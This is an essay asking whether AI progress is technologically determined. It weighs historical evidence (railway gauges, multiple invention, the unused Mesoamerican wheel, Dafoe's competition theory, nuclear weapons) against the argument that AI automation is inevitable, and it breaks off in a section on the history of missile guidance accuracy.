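# Is the path of AI progress fixed? The evidence from the history of military technology

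## What it means for a technology's path to be fixed or contingent

Technological determinism is a family of views that technology develops by its own logic, largely independent of social choices, and shapes society in turn. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), it usually appears as the claim that increasingly capable systems will arrive on a schedule nobody can change. If the path is fixed, a government that restrains its own companies gives up an advantage and gains nothing, and laws can at most help people prepare. If the path is open, calling it inevitable hides choices that people are making.

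According to Merritt Roe Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, historians who have looked closely at where technologies come from generally regard them as social products, open to democratic control. Weapons are a hard case for that view because armed rivals have strong reasons to build whatever the other side might build. If choices mattered even in weapons development, for instance in the accuracy of nuclear missiles, they probably matter for other technologies too.

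A technology's path covers five separate questions: whether anyone builds it, when, in what order relative to other technologies, in what form, and who has it first.

The answers can differ for a single invention, as the aeroplane shows. The writer Brian Potter used an AI model to estimate how early each of a wide range of inventions could have appeared, and *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, summarises the result. Powered flight needed an engine with a lot of power for its weight. Such engines arrived around 1880, which makes the late 1880s the earliest feasible date, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. So the engine had to come before the aeroplane, but the aeroplane could have come perhaps fifteen years earlier than it did. It seems close to certain that somebody would fly, but not that two bicycle makers from Ohio would do it first. The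 form changed too, as later designers dropped the Wrights' front elevator and their method of steering by twisting the wings. On Potter's list, the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete came much longer after they first became feasible.

### Contingent, random, reversible, steerable

On any of the five questions, a technology's path is contingent if the people involved could realistically have made choices that would have changed it. This excludes choices that would have required undiscovered physics, money nobody had, or military leaders who were pacifists.

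The width of railway track is a civilian example that helps to distinguish contingency from related ideas. Over half of the world's railway routes use a gauge (the distance between the rails) of 4 feet 8½ inches. According to the economic historian Douglas Puffert's *Path Dependence*, the engineer George Stephenson had worked with that gauge on horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle. He kept it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and served as the model for many early lines in Britain, continental Europe and North America. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches, and engineers have usually favoured a wider gauge than Stephenson's.

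The outcome was contingent, since the contract could have gone to the other team, but it can still be explained. Stephenson had a sensible reason to stay with what he knew, and the railway presumably had reasons for hiring him. In *Knowing Machines*, a collection of essays on technical change, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie treats the discovery that "things could have been different" as half of the historian's job. The other half is explaining why people chose as they did.

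A contingent choice can still be hard to reverse. Railway builders in the 1820s could easily have chosen a different gauge, but changing it now is very difficult. Spain's gauge differs from France's, and the mismatch has become more costly as the two economies have integrated, but Spain has not changed because conversion would cost an estimated 5 billion US dollars. The economist Paul David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, describes path-dependent processes as both contingent and irreversible.

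A path is steerable if an identifiable actor or group can change it on purpose. A contingent path need not be steerable, as another of Puffert's cases, Britain's coal wagons, shows. Until the middle of the twentieth century, British coal travelled in small, antiquated wagons, many of which belonged to the collieries. By one estimate, modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent. But a railway saved little until most of the old wagons had gone, and the rules obliged it either to carry them at set rates or to pay their owners heavy compensation. Everyone involved could see the problem, but no one could fix it. After the Second World War, the state nationalised both the railways and the mines, and the problem was soon fixed.

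Sometimes a technology's path has no such owner. Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles every year or two. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore’s Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody describes how chip makers, equipment suppliers, universities and governments all work towards the doubling because each needs to know what the rest are aiming at. Even the head of a chip company is largely locked in, since he believes his competitors and suppliers are. They all help to keep the trend going, yet experience it as something that happens to them. Anyone who asks only whether a single firm could have stopped the trend will mistake it for a fact of nature, when it consists entirely of decisions.

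### Why a direction persists

Path dependence means that early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt, so a direction persists after the original reasons for it have gone. Railways no longer need to match the width of horse-drawn coal carts, but the gauge survives because wheels must fit the track, railways never replace all their wheels and track at once, and a new line benefits from connecting to its neighbours.

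The economist Brian Arthur built a model in which the winning technique depends on which buyers happen to come first. In Puffert's version, there are two techniques, A and B, and two types of buyer, one preferring each. Every buyer gets a payoff of 10 from the technique they prefer or 8 from the other, plus 1 for every ten people who have already adopted the one they choose. While the numbers of adopters are close, buyers choose the technique they prefer. Once A leads by more than 20 adopters, even buyers who prefer B do better with A. For example, with 80 users of A and 50 of B, they get 8 + 8 = 16 from A and 10 + 5 = 15 from B. From then on, everyone chooses A and its lead keeps growing.

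The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that people are less passive than this. If B is better in the long run, its owner can sell it below cost at first and recover the money later, so a market should stay stuck with an inferior technique only when switching would cost more than it gains. Their best-known target was the QWERTY keyboard, the standard example since David (1985) used it in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* to argue that remote and partly accidental events can decide an economic outcome. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the experiments behind the rival Dvorak keyboard's large advantage were dubious, and cited studies putting it at 2 to 6 percent at most. Puffert, who reports another expert's estimate of about 10 percent, replies that adopters usually cannot foresee which technique will turn out better, and so cannot act on that knowledge as the objection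 assumes. This evidence makes clear that early choices can settle which of several roughly comparable options survives. It is harder to establish that they can keep a much worse option in place for decades, though the coal wagons are a plausible example.

A technological trajectory is a sustained direction of improvement in a technology, such as ever smaller miss distances for missiles or ever faster computers. Some economists have called these trajectories "natural". MacKenzie dislikes the word because it suggests that a technology, like a thrown stone, needs people only to set it in motion. He thinks trajectories do have momentum, but that people keep supplying it, largely because they expect the trajectory to continue.

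A forecast of technological progress can be a self-fulfilling prophecy, an expectation that comes true because people act on it. The textbook case is a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it is failing and rush to withdraw their money. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) applies this case to expectations about AI. MacKenzie's example is the supercomputer business, where from the mid-1960s to the early 1980s people broadly agreed on how fast the machines would improve, for example tenfold every five years. The designer of one supercomputer, the ETA 10, told MacKenzie that he had started by deciding it must be ten times as fast as its predecessor. A chip expert told him to expect components about four times as fast, so he got the remaining factor of 2.5 by running several processors side by side. The forecast had set the target for his design. It also discouraged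 designers from aiming much higher, because that would have meant greater technical risk and a price that few customers would pay.

MacKenzie does not think believing in a trend is enough to sustain it. Many confident forecasts fail, and the properties of materials help decide which ones can succeed. In a history of Moore's law, Mollick (2006) found that the industry worked to meet the law, but people also revised the law to fit the industry. In 1965 Gordon Moore expected a doubling every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years, and popular accounts later settled on eighteen months. Part of the law's accuracy comes from these revisions.

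### Evidence about what did not happen

Historians can't rerun the 1940s with a different president, so they have to use indirect evidence to judge what would have happened. The evidence people turn to first is independent invention. If two people arrive at the same invention separately, it did not depend on either of them. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace, for example, both arrived at natural selection. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* opens with several pairs of inventors, including Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle, who each invented the jet engine in the 1930s.

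The economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists of famous pairs of independent discoveries show only that such coincidences are possible. Studies that try to count them put the rate at around 2 to 3 percent of scientific papers, or well below that. If a scientist drops a project and the chance of someone else publishing the same idea stays at 2 to 3 percent a year, the chance that nobody has published it after twenty years is between 54 percent (0.97 to the power of 20) and 67 percent (0.98 to the power of 20). Ideas that look important beforehand attract more people. If the yearly chance for those is 10 percent, a figure Clancy picks for illustration, the chance of a twenty-year gap falls to 12 percent. He concludes that the main trunk of knowledge is robust but the positions of its branches and twigs are not. In terms of the five questions, whether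 a big and visible idea arrives may be close to fixed while much of its form is open.

*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) makes the bolder claim that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. Li and colleagues took 12,564 highly cited papers, each of which had largely displaced an older paper in later citations, and treated those that displaced the same paper as versions of a single discovery. They found that breakthroughs came in clusters, a few of them very large. One of their examples is questionable, because they list two 1953 papers on the double helix of DNA as independent even though James Watson and Francis Crick had seen Rosalind Franklin's X-ray results before they published. They also grant that funding, infrastructure and collaboration shape how and when breakthroughs happen, which leaves two of the five questions open.

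Convergence, in which separate groups arrive at the same technology, can happen because only one good solution exists, because one group copied the other, or because both faced the same demand. The cause matters a great deal for weapons. Whittle and von Ohain both developed jet engines in countries that were soon rearming against each other. Their success shows that the jet engine did not depend on Whittle, but it is much weaker evidence that the engine would have been developed in a peaceful 1930s.

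Comparing countries, or the armed services of one country, helps to separate such causes. The First World War divided scientists into two camps. Clancy reports that the share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85 percent, and that the two camps' topics grew more different each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialities. Around 1990 the American mathematician Persi Diaconis found that Soviet colleagues had worked extensively on the kind of problem that had stumped him for twenty years.

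Comparison can also show how costly a choice was. American firms could have automated their machine tools by record-playback, which left control of the machine with the machinist. They chose numerical control instead, in which management prepares the instructions. The historian David Noble, whose study MacKenzie discusses, argued that the firms wanted power over their workers. MacKenzie adds that Japanese manufacturers, who cared less about that, later took much of the market, and that military funding had arguably sheltered the American strategy until then.

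Decisions that nearly went the other way, such as the award of the Liverpool and Manchester contract, are the most direct evidence of contingency, provided the records show that people with the money and the authority weighed the alternative at the time. MacKenzie warns that such records can mislead. The easiest way to defend a design is to call it technically necessary, so those who chose it have an interest in hiding that they had a choice, and after a few decades nobody may remember that there was one. Memoirs can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a decision that was never in doubt sound close. A close decision is also evidence only that the first step could have gone differently, since a cabinet that rejects a project by one vote may approve it the following year.

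The worst bias is survivorship bias. People remember the technologies that somebody built and forget the ones that nobody did, which leave behind a few memos or nothing. The economist William Nordhaus says in Scientific American's *Moore’s law found to apply beyond transistors* that trend laws, almost by definition, work only for technologies that survive. Potter's list has the same bias. Marginal Revolution infers from it that most useful technologies appear quite soon after they become possible, but the list includes only things that somebody eventually invented, so it leaves out any useful device that was feasible in 1850 and that no one has yet thought of. Military history has its own version of the problem. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, observes that the field has generally sidestepped determinism and that its practitioners can slip into deterministic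 explanations without noticing.

### The AI terms

The modern AI systems discussed here are models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers. A computer adjusts these numbers gradually as it processes text, images or other data, and the whole process, from start to finish, is called a training run. Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run models, often measured as a count of arithmetic operations. A large training run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so a developer has to secure chips and electricity well in advance, based on a guess about what the finished model will be able to do. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time.

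Benchmarks are standard sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. People use them to compare models from different developers and to plot progress over time, much as engineers plotted the speed of supercomputers. Once the best models score close to the maximum, researchers can no longer use the benchmark to tell them apart, so they write a harder one. A chart of AI progress over many years therefore usually combines results from several benchmarks.

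## The argument that AI progress follows a fixed path

The fullest recent case that nobody can change the course of AI is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, a start-up whose stated aim is to automate the whole economy. It compares humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put up barriers, but the water reaches the valley floor anyway. It argues that technology in general works this way, so whatever people choose now, much the same inventions will arrive in much the same order and form. The argument has four premises.

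1. Inventions appear soon after their prerequisites, often from several people at once.
2. Societies that have no contact with each other arrive at the same technologies, so a problem often has only one efficient solution.
3. If a technology gives a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage that nothing else can supply, attempts to prevent it fail.
4. AI that can do people's jobs without them is such a technology.

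Barnett and colleagues conclude that somebody will build AI that replaces workers, and that their readers can only choose whether to help build it or leave it to others.

The premises about irresistible technologies and about AI would be enough for that conclusion, so a critic could refute everything the founders say about prerequisites and isolated societies without weakening their case about AI. The founders also don't claim that the date is fixed. They grant that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology, and they urge readers to speed up automation because they expect it to produce new medicines and great wealth. That advice makes sense only if people can change when automation happens. The date could matter a great deal. If researchers learn more each year about how to build advanced AI safely, the same technology may have quite different results if it arrives twenty years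 later.

### Several inventors at once

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found a way to make aluminium by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing an electric current through it. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers at the US patent office for almost identical telephones.

Scholars have collected such cases for more than a century. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. The two sociologists found them in scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks, according to *Progression of the Inevitable*, by the technology writer Kevin Kelly. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions exist and does not depend on any single inventor. They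 also thought that nobody could know in advance that an invention was inevitable, which makes their conclusion an awkward basis for forecasts about AI. By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 examples. He noticed that the idea of multiple discovery had itself been rediscovered repeatedly since at least the early nineteenth century, according to *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*

Barnett and colleagues quote Merton's view that multiple discovery is the normal pattern and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. But Merton set more demanding conditions than they do. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he wrote that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Attention depends partly on who pays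 for research and what a society wants. Hall and Héroult, like the two inventors of the jet engine, worked in countries that already had a use for their inventions.

Even these long lists can't show how often more than one person makes the same invention, because they leave out inventions that only one person made and those that nobody made. Clancy pointed out the same limit for famous pairs. The lists also depend on how broadly their compilers describe an invention. "The telephone" has two inventors, but a particular microphone design may have only one, so a match on a broader description is weaker evidence that the designs were alike.

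Kelly (2010) reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton went back to Ogburn and Thomas's catalogue and found inventors to be close to interchangeable, as if chance had decided who succeeded. The numbers of inventions with two, three or more inventors roughly followed the Poisson distribution, the pattern that results when many people each have a small, independent chance of success. If each possible invention has an average of one successful inventor per decade, the Poisson formula gives 26 percent with two or more inventors in that decade, 37 percent with exactly one, and 37 percent with none. More than a third of feasible inventions can therefore fail to appear even in a decade with many simultaneous inventions. After three such decades, only 5 percent have still not appeared. On these assumptions, almost every feasible invention eventually appears, but its timing is largely luck.

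Barnett and colleagues give GPT-4 as an example of an AI system built soon after it became possible. They infer from the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that enough compute to train a GPT-4-level model first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. But Nvidia made those chips because customers were paying for them. If customers had spent half as much, enough compute would have become available later, and OpenAI might still have needed only two years to use it. The two-year gap shows how quickly OpenAI used the compute, but leaves open how early that compute had to become available.

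The AI entrepreneur Luke Drago accepts that inventions depend on earlier ones but denies that this settles their order. In *Technocalvinism*, he points out that defences against computer attacks do not have to come after better attacks, just as nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields. A determinist can reasonably answer that the most profitable options will come first even where physics does not fix the order. But the argument then depends on the incentives of the people who fund inventions rather than on the logic of inventions, and laws and subsidies can change those incentives.

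### The unused wheel

Barnett and colleagues draw evidence from societies that developed in isolation. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their civilisation had developed separately from his for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues list what the two had in common: irrigated and terraced fields, street grids around central plazas, a concept of zero, currency, monumental stone buildings, a monarch, a hereditary nobility, tax officials and a professional army. They compare these similarities to those between the eyes of octopuses and vertebrates, which evolved separately and work in much the same way.

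The list is impressive, but it compares only two cases. The Spanish had not invented most of these things themselves. They drew on inventions from much of Europe, Asia and North Africa. Zero, for example, came to Europe from India through Arabic mathematics. The entries are also very broad. Two societies can both have "a bureaucracy" and otherwise be run very differently.

Drago's main counterexample is the wheel. People in Mesoamerica, the region of the Aztecs and Maya, put wheels on children's toys but built no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. Bad roads were not the reason, because one raised limestone causeway from the Maya city of Coba runs for over sixty miles. Historians often point to the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago replies that people can push carts and wheelbarrows themselves, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry packs. He adds that Greek craftsmen built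 a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and that nobody made anything as complex until about the fourteenth century AD. Many societies in Africa, Asia and the Americas never formed a state.

One answer is that all of these were delays. *Human agency at stake*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, makes this case against a colleague who had argued that a few people and events have outsized effects, so histories diverge. Both discuss movable type. Chinese printers had it centuries before Gutenberg, but they needed type for thousands of characters, and it changed far less in China than it later did in Europe. The colleague saw this as a divergence, while the post treats both histories as stages on the way to digital text, which handles Chinese as easily as the Latin alphabet. On this view, chance determines how long a divergence lasts, but it will eventually end.

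The reply allows one exception, a catastrophe that destroys humanity or throws it back to the Stone Age. Nuclear weapons make this a large exception. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, received a satellite warning of five incoming American missiles and correctly judged that it was false. If one person's judgement can matter that much, the long-run trend depends on a series of such decisions going well.

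The wheel is also a problem for the delay answer. The Spanish brought carts to Mexico, which is evidence that technologies spread, but not that Mesoamericans would have built carts if left alone. And if the theory sets no time limit, no case can count against it, because any society that lacks a technology might still develop it later. Determinists can sometimes give the better reply that a prerequisite was missing. Cornelis Drebbel built a navigable submarine in 1620, for instance, but nobody could yet supply the propulsion or life support needed to make it useful. It is harder to name a prerequisite that Mesoamericans lacked for building a wheelbarrow.

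Another way to save the theory is to say that such societies were never truly technological. In *No True Scotland*, Matthijs Maas, who writes about the history and governance of technology, tries several tests for which societies should count. If the test is having pyramids, roads and a standing army, the claim that all civilisations converge on these things is circular. If it is leaving lasting monuments, the result depends on building materials. The Kushan empire built a wooden tower some 400 to 700 feet high in what is now Peshawar, but lightning eventually burned it down. Judging societies by how well they treated their people would rule out most ancient empires. Judging them by survival would rule out some of the most advanced, which at times fell to neighbours with simpler technology.

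Maas takes more seriously one further test, whether a society's technologies led towards the industrial revolution. The economic historian Robert Heilbroner argued that capitalism acts on technology like a force field, so technical change followed a more regular path in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or Rome. Maas replies that scholars disagree about what caused the industrial revolution. If the cause was accessible coal, the choices that matter concern mining, and if it was the exchange of ideas through printing, they concern printing. If it was a culture of improvement, earlier choices of technology may hardly matter. He concludes that historians should include societies by default and judge each case on its own terms.

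Maas is right that the wheel's age is no reason to dismiss it as an example. But a version of Heilbroner's point still holds. Mesoamericans could do without carts as long as no rival had them. The difference that matters between societies may be how much competition they face, whatever century they belong to, and the most careful defence of determinism relies on that difference.

### Dafoe's theory of competition

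The political scientist Allan Dafoe published this defence in 2015 and discussed it again in a February 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. By then he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. Dafoe had started his doctorate at Cornell, in a department known for close studies of how people shape technologies. He wanted to explain the large patterns of history, but people there told him that determinism was a straw man that nobody serious believed. He came to think that critics were using the word "determinism" to dismiss a range of related claims.

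The most extreme claim in the family is that technology is an independent force. Lewis Mumford wrote of "the Machine", and Jacques Ellul of "la technique", as something that drives society and that people serve. Later scholars objected that in the actual decisions they examined, they found only people acting on their interests and ideas. Other claims in the family are much easier to accept. One, which Dafoe calls technological politics, is that people build their political aims into physical things. For example, planners gave Paris long, straight boulevards that helped cavalry reach riots. Another, technological momentum, is that sunk costs keep a system going. Once Americans had built spread-out cities around the car, it became hard to create dense centres for pedestrians.

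Dafoe thinks determinists and their critics are often both right, because they study different scales. Researchers who follow the early years of the bicycle or the aeroplane find competing visions and dead ends, and they rightly say that the result could have looked different. Researchers who compare centuries find steady rises in transport speed, the height of buildings and the most energy any civilisation uses. Germany and Japan returned to their earlier paths of economic growth within a decade of the Second World War. Neither kind of study can explain what the other finds. Of the five questions, large-scale evidence mostly concerns whether a capability appears and in what order, and close-up evidence mostly concerns what form it takes and who has it first.

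Dafoe still needed a mechanism that could produce the large patterns without treating technology as a being with wishes. His answer is military-economic adaptationism, in which competition limits the technologies that societies can go without. It works in steps:

1. A new technology makes new ways of living, producing or fighting possible. At this point any group can ignore it.
2. One group uses it in a way that makes the group richer or stronger.
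3. That group's success puts pressure on the others, through trade, conquest or the threat of conquest.
4. The others adopt the technology or lose resources to the groups that have it.
5. Eventually most surviving groups use the technology, including many that never wanted it.

Nobody has to intend this result. Dafoe answers the old saying that technology only opens a door by adding that military and economic competition pushes people through it.

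He regards the mechanism as a special case of a broader theory, sociotechnical selectionism, in which groups try many combinations of tools and customs and some process selects among them. Intense rivalry favours whatever wins wars and markets, so the overall path looks fixed. When rivalry is mild, selection can depend instead on taste, law, religion or the preferences of powerful people, and the historians who stress choice are then right even about the overall path.

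Japan fits the theory well. Its rulers kept foreign contact to a minimum for more than two centuries, while European weapons moved far ahead. American warships forced the country open in the 1850s, and the government that took power in 1868 rebuilt the army, industry and the state on Western models. But pressure does not always produce this response. *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (Haym and Motin 2025) compares Japan with Qing China, which also faced foreign powers but failed to modernise its state, and looks for an explanation in the beliefs of the two elites. China lost wars and territory as a result of its failure, which is consistent with the theory's prediction that countries adapt or lose, but a large country can go several decades without doing either.

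The mechanism also explains how a technology spreads better than it explains how it starts. It operates only once some group has adopted the technology, and it does little to explain which group will be first or when. Dafoe thinks individuals can have a large influence. He joined DeepMind to advise the few people in the room at critical moments, because he thinks much then depends on their ideas and character. Critics say that talk of inevitability deprives people of agency. He answers that people who want to change history will waste their effort unless they have a realistic picture of where the system will resist them.

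### When competition leaves no choice

Dafoe's mechanism would fix a path only if rivalry is strong enough for those who adopt a technology to threaten those who refuse it. The technology must also give adopters a large advantage that they can use soon, and those who refuse it must have no substitute that provides most of the benefit.

A made-up example shows how much depends on these conditions. Two rival countries each produce 100 units a year, spend 5 percent of that on their armed forces and grow by 2 percent a year. One adopts a technology that raises its growth to 5 percent. The other, the holdout, refuses the technology but matches its rival's military spending. After ten years the rival produces 163 units a year and spends 8.1 on its forces. The holdout produces 122, so matching that takes 6.7 percent of its output. After thirty years it takes 11.9 percent. The table shows the share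 the holdout would need to spend under these and other assumptions.

| Case | Rival's growth | Holdout's growth | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large advantage, no substitute | 5% | 2% | 6.7% | 8.9% | 11.9% |
| Small advantage | 2.2% | 2% | 5.1% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| Large advantage, good substitute | 5% | 4.5% | 5.2% | 5.5% | 5.8% |
| Enormous advantage, no substitute | 20% | 2% | 25% | 129% | 655% |

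With a small advantage or a good substitute, the holdout can refuse for a generation at little cost. If the two countries are not really rivals, the holdout need not match anything, and at 2 percent growth it produces 81 percent more after thirty years than at the start. With a 5 percent growth rate and no substitute, refusal gets steadily more expensive, but the United States spent close to a tenth of its output on defence in the late 1950s, so the holdout has about two decades before the burden becomes extreme. With an enormous advantage, it must give in within about ten years. A determinist about AI has to show that AI is something like the case in the bottom row.

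The example leaves out late adoption. If the holdout can copy the technology cheaply in year fifteen, it loses less by waiting than the table suggests. If its rival can use the lead to stop it from catching up, it loses more. If both countries refuse the technology, each goes on spending 5 percent. All the pressure on each country comes from what the other does or might do, so an agreement that both could verify would remove it, and the two countries could together steer the path in the example even when neither could alone.

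### Nuclear weapons, silk and solar panels

Barnett and colleagues argue that governments have restricted nuclear energy but not nuclear weapons because only nuclear energy has substitutes. A country without nuclear power can burn coal or gas or build dams at a similar cost. Nothing else does what nuclear weapons do, and many countries have therefore built and kept them despite international efforts against their spread. Barnett and colleagues also cite controls that failed. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing but could not contain Protestantism. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American limits on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s.

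Nuclear weapons are imperfect evidence for a fixed path. Only nine states have them, the world's total stock is far below its Cold War peak, and no one has used one in war since 1945. Governments have also given up other weapons or declined to build them. Controls on technology have sometimes lasted a long time. China kept silk-making from spreading west for centuries, although the trade was enormously profitable. A determinist can fairly reply that silk is a poor test of a theory about decisive advantages, because it was a luxury that states did not need to survive.

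Drago objects that the essay's claim has narrowed by this stage. It begins by claiming that technologies in general appear almost spontaneously once their prerequisites exist, and ends with a claim about technologies that give a decisive advantage. He offers renewable energy as a case in which people changed the order of development. Wind and solar power could not compete with fossil fuels at first, but governments worried about the climate subsidised them, and they now compete on cost. This is good evidence that a deliberate push can change when a technology matures and which of several alternatives people use. It does not contradict the narrower premise, because fossil fuels and renewables are substitutes, and Barnett and colleagues already say that people can choose between substitutes.

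His more serious charge is that nobody could prove the narrowed claim wrong. If people develop a technology, the determinist calls it decisive, and if they don't, the determinist says it cannot have mattered much. The charge is fair when someone judges the advantage after the fact, but not when they judge it by what people knew at the time of the decision. They can check whether the country had a strong rival, and whether its own experts expected a large advantage and knew of no substitute. If all of this was true of a weapon and governments still went without it for decades, the premise is false, or at least much weaker than Barnett and colleagues need.

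They raise the hard case of human cloning themselves. They explain that cloning would take many decades, if not centuries, to bring a real competitive advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about one human generation. This keeps the premise consistent, but they concede that the world can hold back a feasible technology for a generation if the benefits come slowly, and many people who want to slow AI would be very happy with a delay that long.

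The premise also assumes that humanity will stay as poorly coordinated as it is now. Over the long run people have built larger and larger institutions, and a better-coordinated world could choose its technologies more deliberately. The determinist's best answer is that such a change might take a century or more, while decisions about advanced AI may come within the next few decades or sooner. Advocates of coordination need a way to get governments to agree on this one technology while they still distrust each other about nearly everything else.

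### AI that replaces workers and AI that helps them

Barnett and colleagues argue that a machine could in principle perform any task, so AI could raise productivity almost everywhere, and a country that refused it would quickly fall behind. They think AI that assists workers and leaves them in their jobs, which many people hope for, will lose in the long run to AI that replaces them. In their example, a vacuum cleaner helps a person clean a room faster, but the person still has to be there, whereas a thousand robots that clean on their own can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

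The argument about falling behind supports the claim that countries will adopt AI in some form. It doesn't by itself show that they will adopt fully autonomous AI, because AI that assists people could be a substitute for AI that replaces them. If assistance gives 90 percent of the advantage of full autonomy, the situation resembles the third row of the table, and a country could insist on keeping people in charge without losing much. If it gives 10 percent, the situation is closer to the bottom row. Nobody has measured this share for the whole economy. Barnett and colleagues expect the gap between assistance and full autonomy to be large, and the room-cleaning example explains why it might be, but not how large it is.

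Drago hopes to make the substitute better. He argues that a technology with harmful effects creates a market for its remedy, and that people whose jobs are at risk will pay for tools that keep them competitive. He also thinks that skilled researchers have unusual leverage because so few people can advance the most capable models. Meta reportedly offered one researcher a billion dollars and was turned down. But researchers lose this leverage as AI takes over more of their work, and people who have already lost their incomes cannot pay for tools. Drago recognises the second problem and concludes that the time to invest is now, while ordinary people are still powerful customers. His argument is therefore one of path dependence, in which the form AI takes can be changed for a while and then becomes fixed.

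*Human agency at stake* reaches a different compromise. It accepts that full automation will come but treats who owns the machines and who benefits from them as undecided. On this view, the choice that matters is political and can still be made after the technology arrives. This may be too hopeful, since the people who control a very powerful technology are well placed to resist sharing it.

### A dispute about history

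Barnett and Drago both expect AI to improve quickly and think it could do a great deal of human work. They disagree mainly about what the history of the Aztecs, the atomic bomb and solar power shows. Fisher and Severini (2025) found something similar in *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of the argument over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks, will transform society.

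Fisher and Severini divide participants in the debate into transformationalists and sceptics. Strong transformationalists regard the transformation as certain, and weak ones regard it as likely. Weak sceptics make competing long-range forecasts, while strong sceptics think such forecasts are not worth making. The two camps disagree on three questions: whether something non-biological can be intelligent and whether anyone could tell, how much history predictions should be based on, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stall. Fisher and Severini argue that science cannot prove an answer to any of them.

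The history of long-range forecasts gives some support to this. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, extending a law of acceleration derived from the growth of coal output, predicted that progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil also sees exponential growth throughout history. He thinks that each technology follows an S-curve, rising fast and then levelling off, but that successive technologies together produce an exponential. The forecaster Theodore Modis believes that progress as a whole also follows an S-curve. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72 percent of people, but in the United States it has since passed 90 percent. In these cases the forecaster's prior idea of how history works determined which curve he drew.

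Part of the dispute is empirical, though. A person can be sure that AI will transform society and still think that governments could prevent or redirect the transformation. Two measurable facts bear on whether they could: how much faster an economy grows with autonomous AI than with AI that assists people, and how quickly a latecomer can catch up. Whether a machine is truly intelligent matters much less here, because a machine that does someone's job displaces that person either way.

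Fisher and Severini's most important point is that if AGI does become inevitable, the main reason will be that enough powerful competitors believed it was. The writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to be first to build superintelligent machines, because the prize was so large. Companies and governments that accept this have a reason to race, and others take their racing as evidence that the race is real. AGI's inevitability would then be a self-fulfilling prophecy, like the supercomputer designs that MacKenzie described. But a supercomputer designer who doubted the trend risked building a machine that nobody bought, while a government that doubts the race risks defeat, or thinks it does.

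Drago points out that Mechanize ends its essay with a job advertisement, and argues that nobody would need recruits if the outcome were certain. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a company can believe that someone will automate the economy and still hire people to make it happen sooner or to profit from it. But Mechanize's founders cannot use the certainty of the outcome to excuse their own part in it. In *There Is Only One Technology*, Miessler (2026) traces the inevitability of AI to the first person who tied a chipped stone to a stick, and says he likes the idea because it takes guilt and blame out of the conversation. But even if someone was always going to build AI, its builders still chose to do it themselves, and they chose how fast and with what precautions.

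## How American land-based missiles became accurate

The United States put its first Minuteman missiles into underground silos in 1962. If it had fired them at the Soviet Union, about half the warheads would have landed within two kilometres of their targets. The MX missile, which entered service in 1986 under the name Peacekeeper, cut that distance to about 100 metres. People readily take a trend like this, a twentyfold improvement in 24 years, for a law of technology.

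MacKenzie chose it as his test case for that reason. He interviewed engineers who built the guidance systems, officers who bought them and former secretaries of defence. He published a first version of his argument in a 1987 chapter on missile accuracy. The full version, *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), argues that missiles became accurate because particular laboratories and parts of the armed forces wanted accuracy and persuaded others to pay for it.

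### Steering without an outside signal

The engines of a long-range ballistic missile push it for a few minutes, and then the warhead coasts through space and falls on its target. The guidance system must therefore finish steering before the warhead separates. Minuteman used inertial guidance, which steers by instruments on board and needs no outside signal that an enemy could jam.

The basic instrument is the accelerometer, which measures how hard the engines are pushing the missile. A computer adds up the acceleration over time to get the speed, and adds up the speed to get the distance covered. For example, a rocket that starts at rest and gains 30 metres per second every second for 100 seconds ends up moving at 3,000 metres per second, 150 kilometres from where it started. The accelerometer does not register gravity, because gravity pulls equally on the instrument and its contents, so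 the computer has to add gravity's effect from a stored description of the Earth's pull.

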